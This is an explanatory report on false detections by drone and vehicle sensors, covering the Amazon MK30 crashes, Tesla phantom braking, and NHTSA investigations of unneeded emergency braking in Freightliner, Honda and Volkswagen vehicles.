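Water is harder for a drone's downward sensors to read than plastic because it reflects little infrared light and moves. On 7 October 2024, a DJI Matrice 300 was surveying about 1 m above the River Thames in London. Its pilot paused the mission to avoid a pier, and the drone unexpectedly dropped into the water. The AAIB recorded the event briefly and did not determine the cause.

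CHIRP believes that the downward obstacle sensors were responsible. It understands that some versions of the Matrice 300 switch these sensors on automatically below 5 m. The drone then measures its height both from air pressure and from infrared light reflected off the surface, and the two measurements may differ over water. According to the manual, the infrared system works only on large, diffuse surfaces that reflect more than 10% of the light, and the vision system may not work properly over water. CHIRP's board would have turned off the downward vision system for such a low hover.

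The theory works only if the infrared sensor overestimated the drone's height. If a drone holding a height of 1 m gets a reading of 3 m and the software acts on it, the software will command a 2 m descent and the drone will reach the water after 1 m. A reading that was too short would make the drone climb instead. CHIRP did not specify which way the sensor erred, and the AAIB's short record gives no sensor readings.

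The pressure sensor could also have been wrong for reasons unrelated to the water. Near sea level, air pressure changes by about 12 pascals for each metre of height, and air moving at 4.5 m/s can change the pressure at a badly sheltered sensor by as much. The airflow around a drone changes when it stops moving forwards, so this explanation would fit the timing, which CHIRP's does not address. However, it is no better supported by flight data than CHIRP's.

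Whatever the cause, the pilot had almost no time to respond, because an object dropped from 1 m hits the water in less than half a second. If CHIRP is right, the only override that could have helped was turning the sensors off beforehand, and the pilot would have had to work that out from a manual that CHIRP's board found "a little confusing". The manual describes the sensors as suited to reflective obstacles but warns against highly reflective surfaces, without giving an upper limit for reflectivity.

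### Two delivery drones that registered a landing in mid-air

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones on test flights at the company's range in Pendleton, Oregon, detected a surface that was not there. Both were MK30s, a six-propeller model that takes off, flies and lands without a pilot at the controls.

The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, republished in Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). After dropping a package at a dummy house, one drone returned to its landing pad, cut power to its propellers at 217 feet (66 m) and fell. Four minutes later another did the same at 183 feet (56 m). Nobody was hurt, though the first drone would have hit the ground at about 130 km/h, ignoring air resistance.

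A faulty height reading after a software update caused the crashes. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) quotes the NTSB as telling the New York Post that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down". The software then shut off the motors, as it would after a normal landing.

This system was a landing detector, not an obstacle-avoidance system, and it did not override a pilot. It made the same kind of error as the systems in the earlier cases, detecting a surface where there was only air, but the result was far worse because of the action that the detection triggered.

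### How rain can look like the ground

The MK30 measures its height with lidar, which times how long a pulse of light takes to reflect back. A pulse takes 440 nanoseconds to return from the ground 66 m below, but only 2 nanoseconds from a raindrop 30 cm below the sensor. If the software treats the raindrop's reflection as the ground's, it computes a height of 30 cm, which may be what the sensor reads when the drone is on its landing pad.

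A raindrop's reflection is normally too faint to register, but the ground's reflection is also faint when the drone is high up. Light scattered back from the ground weakens with the square of the distance, so from 66 m it is about 4,400 times weaker than from 1 m. To detect dark asphalt from that height, a lidar needs a sensitive detector, which also picks up more rain, mist and dust. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the sensors more easily confused by rain. DroneDJ describes the change as an increase in the lidar's sensitivity.

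Software can reject many such errors. A height reading that falls from 66 m to zero in a tenth of a second implies an impossible descent speed of 660 m/s. An air-pressure sensor would also reveal the error, since the pressure at 66 m is about 800 pascals lower than at the ground, a far larger difference than wind is likely to produce. Bloomberg did not report whether the MK30's software made either check.

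Rain may not have been the trigger. Bloomberg, which had reviewed NTSB documents, described the drones as flying through light rain. But according to a later article in the aviation magazine FLYING, *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The probable cause in the NTSB record, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", with no mention of rain. The accounts may be compatible, since a light shower can miss a weather station, but the evidence for the software update is much firmer than the evidence for rain.

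Amazon wrote in early 2025 that dust could also sometimes interfere with one of the MK30's altitude sensors, which in extremely rare cases could have given the drone a wrong height. The company had noticed the interference in flights around Phoenix but reported no safety event in service there.

### The missing switches

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, which were pushed in when the aircraft touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's sources said the MK27 registered a landing only if two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. Three people familiar with the crashes told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented them.

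A simple calculation supports these sources. Suppose each of the three sensors falsely indicates a landing on one flight in 1,000, and their errors are independent. A drone relying on lidar alone would shut down in the air once in 1,000 flights. One that needed two of the three sensors to agree would do so about three times in a million. If each sensor also fails to register a real landing one time in 1,000, the vote reduces that error by the same factor. With only two sensors, a designer would have to choose which of the two errors to reduce.

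The figures are invented, and the important assumption is that the failures are independent. Mud could jam both switches at once. But rain or dust that causes a false lidar reading will not push in a metal prong, so the switches would have been a good check on this failure.

Amazon disputed the claim. Its spokeswoman, Kate Kudrna, called Bloomberg's reporting "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than its predecessors. Amazon could fairly argue that a drone's safety depends on its whole design and that switches can fail too. One of Bloomberg's sources suggested that Amazon removed the switches because it had meant the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops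 packages from about 13 feet (4 m) and doesn't need to land there.

That change of plan makes the switches less useful in one way but does not reduce the harm of falsely detecting a landing at 66 m. Kudrna also told Bloomberg that the company now used multiple sensor inputs, so that an incorrect lidar reading could not cause an accident. The old two-of-three vote used the same principle, even if the additional inputs are not switches.

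### Why the action matters more than the sensor

The formula for weighing errors in obstacle avoidance also applies to landing detection, but there a false detection does more harm than a missed one. If a missed obstacle is 500 times as harmful as a false stop, a camera drone should brake when the probability of an obstacle reaches 0.2%. A landing detector stops the motors, so a false detection in flight destroys the aircraft and endangers anyone below, while a missed landing leaves the propellers turning for a few more seconds. If the false detection is 500 times as harmful, the motors should stop only when the probability that the drone is on the ground exceeds 500/501, or 99.8%.

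A lidar reading of 30 cm in the rain is therefore a sensible reason to slow a descent, but it might be far too weak to justify stopping the motors. Stopping them requires more evidence, such as a reading from a second kind of sensor or a few seconds without movement. An update that makes a sensor more sensitive can improve automatic braking but make automatic shutdown more dangerous, so engineers have to test it against every action that uses the reading.

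Whether the action can be reversed also matters. A drone that brakes or hovers by mistake can move again when the reading clears. Restarting the motors of a falling drone would be much harder, because there would be less than four seconds to recognise the error and regain control.

### What the fix has been shown to do

Amazon paused its commercial deliveries on 17 January 2025 to change the software. It told GeekWire that the December crashes were not the "primary reason" and that it expects incidents at the closed site where it tests aircraft past their limits. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that on 12 March the FAA approved a test plan that, in the agency's words, "validates numerous software updates, including updates to the altitude sensing systems". Deliveries had resumed by the beginning of April. Kudrna declined to describe how the new altitude sensing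 works.

Amazon reported 5,166 test flights, totalling 908 hours. If all of them had used the new software and none had ended in a false landing, the rate of false landings would be below about one in 1,700 flights, with 95% confidence. The true rate could be far lower, but that many flights can't establish it. Amazon aims to make 500 million deliveries a year by 2030, and even one false landing in a million flights would then mean 500 falling drones a year. Evidence for a rate below one in a million has to come from the design and from tests in which engineers deliberately feed the software false heights.

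The MK30's later accidents in service have involved real objects. Two of the drones hit the same crane in Arizona in October 2025, and another cut an internet cable in Texas the next month. Gil (2026) reported in *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* that the drones were still making deliveries in November 2026, when one struck a fibre-optic cable and a garage while taking off in Michigan.

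## Unexpected braking in Tesla cars, 2021 to 2026

From late 2021, hundreds of Tesla drivers in the United States complained that their cars had braked at speed on clear roads, a problem they called phantom braking. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened investigation PE22002 on 16 February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026 without a recall.

NHTSA's opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2022), covered an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars of model years 2021 and 2022. The agency had received 354 complaints from drivers in nine months, describing rapid deceleration "without warning, at random, and often repeatedly in a single drive cycle". NHTSA (2022) counted 758 complaints by May, when it sent Tesla its first list of questions. When the investigation closed, the count was 1,182. By then it covered 695,000 cars, presumably because Tesla was still building the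 2022 models when the case opened.

*U.S. investigates 416,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking reports* (Lincoln Daily News) describes a preliminary evaluation (PE) as the first phase before a possible recall demand. The Tesla evaluation lasted more than four years and did not move past that phase.

### A typical event

NHTSA's closing document, *ODI Resume* (2026), describes what drivers typically reported. A car travelling at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane to explain it. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

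Those ranges cover both mild and violent braking. Losing 10 mph in three seconds is a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, which is ordinary braking for a traffic light. Losing 20 mph in one second is a deceleration of 8.9, close to the most that tyres can achieve on a dry road and well above the 5 that UN Regulation 152 requires for emergency braking. NHTSA does not give the distribution, but most events probably fell somewhere between. One owner quoted in FenderBender's *NHTSA Requests Tesla Response by June 20 on 'Phantom Braking'* said the braking was so violent that "my head snapped forward".

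The loss of speed also depends on how fast the driver reacts. A car braking at 3 metres per second squared loses 10 mph in a second and a half, about the time a surprised driver might need to press the accelerator. If the driver takes three seconds, the car loses 20 mph. Some of the events may therefore have been limited to a loss of 10 to 20 mph because the drivers pressed the accelerator.

Drivers can get quicker at responding with practice. In *NHTSA Complaint #11479245*, republished on the website VehicleFlaws, a driver describes several such events between San Diego and Tucson. After a couple of them, the driver stayed ready to press the accelerator, which helps with later events but not the first.

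### Cruise control or emergency braking

NHTSA attributes the braking to adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Tesla calls its version Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, and NHTSA defines Autopilot as that feature combined with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The investigation also covered Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more extensive driver-assistance package. According to the closing document, the unexpected braking did not occur with these features off and was "separate and distinct" from automatic emergency braking, which monitors the road at all times and sounds a warning when it intervenes.

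The distinction between cruise control and AEB matters to drivers because they can leave cruise control off and lose only a convenience. Cruise control can also be expected to make more errors, because it adjusts to ordinary traffic long before a crash is imminent and so has to act on weaker evidence than AEB does.

The complaints are harder to sort into categories than the closing document suggests. In its May 2022 letter, NHTSA defined the alleged defect to include unnecessary emergency braking, false collision warnings and missed emergency braking. Its second letter, *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), dropped missed braking but kept the other two.

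The agency also cut its count of complaints up to the day the case opened from 354 to 314, and the list in NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) omits about 40 of the original complaints. One omitted complaint, vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11444832* (2021), describes phantom braking that often set off the collision warnings. NHTSA gives no reason for the omissions, though leaving out AEB events would fit its definition.

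But the final list still includes the Tucson complaint, in which the first event included a collision alert and "very abrupt braking". It also includes VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11450616*, from a driver whose car regularly sounded an alert and braked hard for large oncoming trucks that were in their own lane. A collision warning can sound without AEB braking, so neither complaint proves that AEB was involved, but they suggest that drivers could not always tell which system had acted. NHTSA's investigations of other makers concerned AEB itself.

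### Recall 21V846

Some Teslas did brake falsely through automatic emergency braking (AEB) in the same period, because of a software fault. Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a new software version over the air to cars in its early-access programme for Full Self-Driving. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), its formal notice to NHTSA, explains that the car's two computer chips could fail to communicate properly when the car woke from a standby mode in which one of them was asleep. The neural networks that analysed video on the chip that had been asleep then ran less consistently than intended. The software could compute negative velocities for nearby vehicles, which led to false collision warnings and false AEB.

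Tesla does not define a negative velocity, but the software was presumably treating those vehicles as moving towards the car. If a vehicle 30 m ahead is travelling at the same speed as the Tesla, the gap stays constant. But if the software wrongly computes a closing speed of 20 m/s, it predicts a collision in 1.5 seconds, which is within the range where AEB typically brakes.

Customers began reporting false braking on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. It restored older software on the other cars or switched off their collision warning and automatic emergency braking until the corrected software arrived.

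By Sunday evening, Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a correction. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. Tesla decided on Tuesday to issue a recall. In its first filing, on 29 October, Tesla reported that all but 17 of 11,704 cars had the corrected software. The final count was 11,728 cars, all updated by 12 November. Tesla had 39 customer reports that might relate to the fault and knew of no crashes or injuries.

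Engineers fixed the fault in about a day because they could trigger it on demand and compare the software with the previous version. The braking in PE22002 seemed random to drivers, and NHTSA did not identify a broken component or a faulty line of code that caused it.

### Cameras without radar

Tesla stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y in North America, starting with May 2021 deliveries, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021). GearBrain's *Why Tesla is now shipping cars without radar sensors for Autopilot* reported that Tesla began with these models because they sold the most and would quickly provide real-world data. PE22002 covers the same two models.

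One argument for removing radar was that it caused false detections itself. Yoney (2021), in *Watch Tesla Vision Development Explained By Company's AI Guru*, notes that radar has poor vertical resolution and can give false readings at manhole covers or overpasses. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said the camera system had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was "starting to contribute noise".

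Cameras make different mistakes, such as misjudging distance. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Kilian Weinberger, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that Tesla's front cameras were too close together to measure distance by triangulation, as a drone's stereo cameras do. He thought the software probably learned to infer distance from visual cues instead. Leaf Jiang, whose company develops the triangulation method, said that an adult 50 m away and a child 25 m away can look much the same in an image. A car travelling at 30 m/s would reach the adult in 1.7 seconds and the child in 0.8.

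Closing speed is also harder to measure with cameras. Radar gets it directly from the change in frequency of the reflected signal, but a camera system has to infer it from changes in the image. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a car 100 m ahead is 1.8 m wide, so its image is 18 pixels wide. If both cars travel at the same speed, the width should stay the same. If the software mistakenly measures 19 pixels half a second later, it calculates that the car is 95 m away and the closing speed is about 10 metres per second, or 23 mph. Cruise control that used this figure would slow the car. Real software combines many frames and cues, which makes such errors rarer and smaller.

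Some complaints fit this kind of error. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11481352*, a driver reported that the car braked on a 70 mph road for a truck 12 to 15 seconds ahead, or roughly 400 m, when the two vehicles were on neighbouring hilltops. On a flat road, nearer vehicles appear lower in the image. This does not hold on hills, so software that relied on it could greatly underestimate the distance to the truck.

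Shadows do not reflect radar, but a camera records them as dark shapes that the software may misclassify as objects. In its May 2022 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its tests of shadow patterns, glare on the horizon and dirty cameras.

The evidence that removing radar caused the problem is limited. NHTSA writes that Tesla's data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with the transition" to cameras alone in mid-2021, but the agency claims only this match in timing. Cars with radar could make similar errors. In *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes researchers who made a Tesla Model X stop in the road by briefly displaying a road sign on a digital billboard. Tesla was still fitting radar to that model in 2021.

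A better test would have been to compare 2021 cars delivered before May, which had radar, with those delivered later. NHTSA asked Tesla for each car's manufacturing date and hardware version, but its closing document contains no such comparison.

### Counting the reports

NHTSA's closing table lists 1,182 complaints to the agency, 25,731 reports held by Tesla, and 3,547 under "Other". According to a footnote, the last figure counts unique vehicle identification numbers, so it refers to cars rather than incidents. The total of 25,900 excludes about 1,000 duplicates.

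The 25,900 reports amount to 3.7 per 100 of the 695,000 cars, but this doesn't mean that 3.7% of the cars had the problem. NHTSA had told Tesla to count repeat incidents separately, and to count a customer's complaint and a field report about the same incident as two reports. If the 3,547 cars account for all the reports, about 0.5% of the cars were affected, with an average of seven reports each. The number of actual events may still be much higher, since many drivers never report one. In vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11484195* (2022), a driver described phantom braking once every few miles on an empty two-lane highway.

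Complaints also rise with publicity. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla phantom braking complaints result in NHTSA investigation* (2022) counted 107 between November 2021 and January 2022, or about 36 a month, against 34 in the previous 22 months, or about 1.5 a month. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with the October 2021 recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage.

Tesla released two software updates, in February and March 2022, to reduce unexpected deceleration. NHTSA records 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA does not specify whether these are complaints it received, but they probably are, given how few there are.

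The decline is large, but the two updates may not be the main reason. More than 400 of the 1,182 complaints appear to have reached NHTSA after 4 May 2022, when both updates were out. The driver on the two-lane highway complained in September 2022 that the braking had worsened after a newer update. Later software may have helped more, and some owners may have stopped using cruise control or stopped complaining. In 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for comparison data on 2023 and 2024 models but did not publish a result.

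### The car behind

NHTSA closed the case partly because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It found no collisions and concluded that the braking did not shorten the distance to the following vehicle enough to cause one.

Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed and the front one slows by Δv. The driver behind copies the braking exactly, but after a delay of τ seconds. The follower therefore goes through every speed τ seconds later than the car in front, and the gap shrinks by

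gap lost = Δv × τ.

If the front car slows by 20 mph (8.9 metres per second) and the car behind starts braking 1.5 seconds later, equally hard and to the same speed, the gap between them shrinks by about 13 m. This distance is the same however hard the cars brake.

| Speed lost by the car in front | 1-second delay | 1.5-second delay | 3-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 4 m | 7 m | 13 m |
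| 20 mph | 9 m | 13 m | 27 m |
| Full stop from 30 m/s (67 mph) | 30 m | 45 m | 90 m |

At 30 metres per second, a driver following one second behind has a gap of 30 m. If the car ahead slows by 20 mph and the follower takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks to 17 m. That is uncomfortable but not a collision, so the calculation supports NHTSA's view for a typical event and a reasonably alert follower.

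The margin is smaller in other conditions. A driver half a second behind has a 15 m gap and would have less than 2 m left. One who is a full second behind but looks away for three seconds would have 3 m left. A following truck may also brake less hard than the car in front. If the car loses 20 mph at 8.9 metres per second squared and the truck brakes at 3, the truck uses up about 9 m more of the gap, or 22 m in total. If the car in front came to a full stop, even a follower braking equally hard would use up 45 m, more than the whole one-second gap.

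The absence of crashes is stronger evidence than the arithmetic. If an average of one report in 8,600 involved a crash, the chance of finding none among 25,900 would be only about 5%, assuming the reports are independent. Since many events go unreported, the risk per event is probably lower. However, some crashes may be missing from the reports because a driver hit from behind may blame the other driver and never mention the braking to NHTSA or Tesla. On the other hand, an owner with a damaged car has more reason to complain than one who was only frightened.

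The finding also depends partly on drivers protecting themselves by pressing the accelerator and, in some cases, by not using cruise control in traffic. The driver who reported the truck on the hilltop advised against using cruise control with another vehicle less than 5 to 8 seconds behind, which rules out most busy roads. Tesla answered a complaint from the driver in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11604996* with the owner's manual warning that the car may occasionally brake "when not required".

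In its 2024 letter, NHTSA asked for the peak deceleration, duration and speeds in 148 clips that an earlier Tesla investigation had apparently classed as false slowdowns. These measurements could show how hard the cars braked. Tesla needed until October to answer, partly because staff had to review the recorded data by hand, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE22002-02* (2024). In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep marked parts of its final response secret permanently, arguing that they would help competitors.

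The closing document contains no measurements from those clips. Its range of 10 to 20 mph comes from drivers' allegations. People judge speed poorly in a sudden slowdown, though the drivers could have read their speed from the screen. NHTSA states that closing the case is not "a finding by NHTSA that a safety-related defect does not exist", and it reserves the right to act again.

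## Unneeded emergency braking in Honda and Volkswagen cars and Freightliner trucks

NHTSA closed the Tesla case after finding no collisions. It has also investigated braking on apparently clear roads in Freightliner trucks, two groups of Honda cars and the Volkswagen Atlas. In each of these four cases, some drivers reported crashes. These complaints concern automatic emergency braking, not cruise control.

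NHTSA has moved each investigation from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed study after which it may ask for a recall. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have closed any of the four investigations or obtained a recall.

### Daimler's trucks

NHTSA opened the newest of these investigations, EA25006, on 23 October 2025. It covers an estimated 250,000 Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks of model years 2017 to 2022, built by Daimler Truck North America. According to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), the agency had reviewed reports about 347 different trucks. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death.

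NHTSA does not describe the fatal case and says only that the reports "may relate to" the alleged defect. Its summary table lists one fatal incident but no deaths. The table gives 345 reports from Daimler, while the text gives 315. The lower figure is probably correct, because it and the 32 complaints NHTSA received directly add up to 347.

NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2023), which opened the preliminary evaluation with 18 complaints, describes braking that ranged from a momentary touch to a complete stop in the travel lane. Daimler later told the agency that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by 5 mph. By the gap calculation used for the Teslas, a follower who reacts in 1.5 seconds loses about 3 m of gap when the truck slows by 5 mph and 45 m when it stops from 67 mph. A few full stops could therefore do more harm than hundreds of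 brief slowdowns.

### How radar reports an obstacle that is not in the way

AEB systems of this period commonly combined a front-mounted radar with a camera behind the windscreen. The radar measures distance by timing the echoes of its radio waves, and also measures closing speed. Neither measurement distinguishes a stopped car from a bridge, a sign or a steel plate, because a truck travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) closes on all of them at 30 m/s.

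The software therefore needs to know the direction of the echo, but many older radars measured direction only from side to side. Suppose a radar sits 0.5 m above the road and its beam spreads 5 degrees up and 5 degrees down. At 60 m, the top of the beam is almost 6 m above the road, so it strikes a bridge with a clearance of 4.9 m. A radar that cannot measure height cannot determine how high in the beam the echo came from, so the bridge may look like a stopped truck.

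In this example the beam passes under the bridge once the truck is within 50 m. If the truck started braking at 60 m, with 2 seconds to collision, it would lose the echo a third of a second later. By then it would have slowed by about 4 mph at a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. That is close to Daimler's account of a typical event, although real software usually keeps tracking a lost target for a moment and would brake a little longer. Trucking Dive, a trade news site, reported that some of the Freightliner complaints described braking near bridges and overhead signs.

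Metal on the road can also cause false detections. A steel plate over a trench is thin enough to drive across, but its edges reflect radar. When NHTSA's test centre drove a Cascadia towards such a plate, the truck braked hard. Daimler objected that the plate did not represent real-world driving. Road crews lay steel plates on roads, so the objection is convincing only if the test plate was unusual or if trucks meet such plates too rarely to matter.

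Two months before NHTSA upgraded its investigation, Daimler Truck North America's *Detroit Assurance Kentucky Interstate 71 Road Hazard* (2025) warned customers about a bridge near Louisville that trucks drive over. Something on the southbound side can make Daimler's braking system, Detroit Assurance, detect a hazard that isn't there and brake. The letter advises drivers to avoid the bridge until the state's transport department fixes the problem. It advises those who do use it to keep to the far-right lane, where braking may be least likely, or be ready to override AEB. Daimler's engineers inspected the site and thought that other makers' systems probably had the same trouble there.

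False detections like this one happen at particular places, sometimes only in one lane, so a dealer who test-drives the truck on another road will probably find nothing wrong.

Small errors in the measured direction of a real vehicle can also make it appear to be in the wrong lane. If a knock turns the radar by 2 degrees, everything 100 m ahead appears to shift sideways by 3.5 m, nearly the width of a lane, and a slower truck in the next lane appears to be directly ahead. Even a perfectly aligned radar can mistake a car parked just beyond a bend for an obstacle in the vehicle's path, the case that Regulation 152 covers. A metal crash barrier can reflect the radar signal, so that the radar detects a second copy of a nearby vehicle where there is none.

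Volkswagen's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* (2022), a service bulletin for dealers, limits radar misalignment to 0.8 degrees either way. It warns that heavy loads and hitch-mounted carriers can change the radar's angle by altering the car's ride height. If the rear of a car with 3 m between its axles sinks by 5 cm, the radar tilts upwards by about 1 degree. In the bridge example, this would keep the bridge in the beam for 0.6 seconds instead of a third of a second.

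### Filtering false targets with a camera

A camera measures distance and closing speed less well than radar, but it can recognise the back of a car and locate it relative to the lane markings. Software that combines the two, known as sensor fusion, checks whether the camera has detected a vehicle in the same direction as a radar target. If it has, the software uses the radar's distance and speed. If not, the software can discard the target, wait for more readings or only warn the driver. Freightliner's *Detroit Assurance Suite of Safety Systems*, a marketing sheet for a newer Cascadia than those under investigation, describes "fused camera and radar technology" that tracks vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians more than 14 times a second.

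Requiring the radar and camera to agree removes many false detections caused by bridges, signs and plates. As with the drone that brakes only when two sensors agree, it also makes the system miss more obstacles, for example when low sun or darkness keeps the camera from recognising a stopped truck. Both sensors can also produce a false detection at the same place. At a bridge, the radar receives an echo from the steel overhead while the camera records a dark band of shadow in the same direction. If the software classifies the shadow as a vehicle, the false target passes the check.

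Designers can ease this trade-off by making the system respond more strongly when the evidence is stronger. In its questions to Daimler, NHTSA listed three levels of response: a warning, partial braking and full braking. A system could brake partially for a target that only the radar detects, and fully once the camera confirms it. A false echo from a bridge would then slow the vehicle by only a few miles per hour.

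### A rival system on the same trucks

NHTSA compared four braking systems on the trucks. It found that three versions of Detroit Assurance (2.0, 4.0 and 5.0) were "failing at similar rates". The fourth system, OnGuard, made by the supplier Wabco, had a significantly lower rate of claims on the same models and model years.

This comparison is better evidence than one between makers because the trucks have the same cabs and brakes and work on the same kinds of road, and their drivers have heard the same news. If false stops were an unavoidable result of putting AEB on a Cascadia, the two systems should have drawn similar numbers of claims. The difference suggests that Detroit Assurance's sensors or software contribute to the problem, and the similar rates of its three versions suggest that Daimler's updates did not remove the cause.

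However, the comparison does not show that OnGuard is safer, because a system that never braked would draw no complaints of false braking. OnGuard may have a higher trigger threshold and miss more real obstacles, and NHTSA has published nothing about how often either system fails to brake when it should.

Fleets also choose which system to order, so OnGuard trucks may run on different routes or be better maintained. Some owners may complain to Wabco instead of Daimler. NHTSA has not published the number of trucks with each system or the claims behind the rates, so outsiders cannot check how large the difference is.

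In *Information Request ID EA25006-01*, a letter dated 27 April 2026, NHTSA asked Daimler for its false braking targets and its system's receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of real obstacles a system detects against its share of false alarms as the trigger threshold varies. With curves for both systems, NHTSA could tell whether OnGuard detects obstacles better or merely brakes less readily. NHTSA also asked how Daimler's system compared with its rivals in tests. Daimler's reply was due on 8 June 2026, and the letter is the latest public step in the case.

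### Honda and Volkswagen

The largest investigation, EA24002, concerns Honda's CR-V and Accord. It began in February 2022, five days after the Tesla case, when NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) covered 1.73 million cars and listed 278 complaints. In April 2024 the agency upgraded the case and added newer model years. By then it had 1,294 complaints. Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles* reported that the case covered 2.99 million cars and that Honda knew of 1,991 reports. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries.

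NHTSA opened a second Honda case, EA25002, in January 2025. It covers the Insight and Passport (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025). The Volkswagen case, EA24004, dates from December 2024 and covers the 2019 Atlas (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2024). NHTSA uses the same title for all these documents.

| Investigation | Vehicles | Vehicles with reports | Per 1,000 vehicles | Crash reports | Injury reports |
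|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA25006, Freightliner and Western Star trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 1.4 | 24 | 13 |
| EA24002, Honda CR-V and Accord | 2,990,000 | at most 3,285 | at most 1.1 | 47 | 93 |
| EA25002, Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| EA24004, Volkswagen Atlas (2019) | 101,066 | 187 | 1.9 | 1 | 4 |

The figure of 3,285 is the sum of the complaints to NHTSA and the reports known to Honda, without allowing for overlap. NHTSA's table lists three injury incidents for the Insight and Passport, but its text lists two.

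About 7% of the truck reports involve a crash, compared with less than 1% for the Atlas, Insight and Passport. Trucks may be more dangerous when they brake without cause, because a car that runs into the back of a trailer can slide beneath it. But fleet managers may be less likely than car owners to report an event that did no damage, which would raise the share of their reports that involve a crash.

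Honda told NHTSA that some customers "possibly had an inadequate understanding" of the system and its limits. Volkswagen gave nearly the same answer. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal.

The two accounts can both be true. Some drivers may have complained about nuisance activations, such as braking for a real car that was about to turn off the road, and a better explanation might have reassured them. The dealers may also have been right that the system worked as designed, since a radar can mistake a bridge for a truck without any faulty part. Engineers call the study of such hazards safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, and the 2026 letter to Daimler requests any SOTIF assessments of its braking. But working as designed does not make a system safe, because a vehicle that brakes falsely will still lose speed even if the driver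 understands the system's limits.

Volkswagen's bulletin describes how a dealer handles such a complaint. The technician checks the car for damage and stored faults, has the owner fill in a questionnaire, and then reads the car's log of the date, time, mileage and type of recent interventions, from an early warning to automatic braking. If the log is empty, or shows only a warning on the date in question, the dealer refers the owner to the manual and a website. If the car did brake by itself, the technician checks the radar's alignment. The case goes to Volkswagen's engineers, with photographs of the sensors and a map of where the braking happened, only if the alignment is correct and nothing suggests a heavy hitch load. In July 2022 the bulletin offered no production fix.

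Nissan had responded differently to an earlier case by offering owners a free software update. In 2019, according to Claims Journal, NHTSA was investigating more than 550,000 Rogue cars after over 840 complaints, with 14 reported crashes, and examining whether the update was enough.

NHTSA found that the 2019 Atlas had the highest rate of reports among comparable Volkswagens, and dropped the 2018 model because its rate was similar to the others. Subtracting the 2019 figures from those for both years leaves 77 reports for about 55,000 cars from 2018, or 1.4 per 1,000, compared with 1.9 for 2019. The gap is modest, and NHTSA does not explain what changed between the two model years.

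### What the driver can do once the brakes are on

According to Honda's *Collision Mitigation Braking System (CMBS)*, a page from an owner's manual, pressing the accelerator partway does not stop the automatic braking, but pressing it fully does. A driver holding a steady speed already has the pedal partly down. To cancel unneeded braking, the driver would have to floor it, which is an unnatural thing to do during an emergency stop.

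A distracted driver about to hit a real car may have a foot resting on the accelerator, so AEB is designed not to cancel in that case. A full press is much clearer evidence that the driver wants to override the brakes, but requiring one also makes false braking harder to stop. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11687065*, the owner of a 2024 CR-V, a newer model than those under investigation, complained that "there is nothing the driver can do" once the brakes engage. The owner may not have known about the full press.

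In its letters to Honda and Daimler, NHTSA asked whether the driver must fully release the accelerator before pressing it to override the system. If so, and if the extra movement took half a second, the vehicle would lose another 5 or 6 mph at a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. NHTSA also asked which other inputs cancel the braking and how long the driver must apply them. Steering may be one, since the UN rule for AEB mentions it, but swerving because of a false obstacle can put the vehicle into the next lane.

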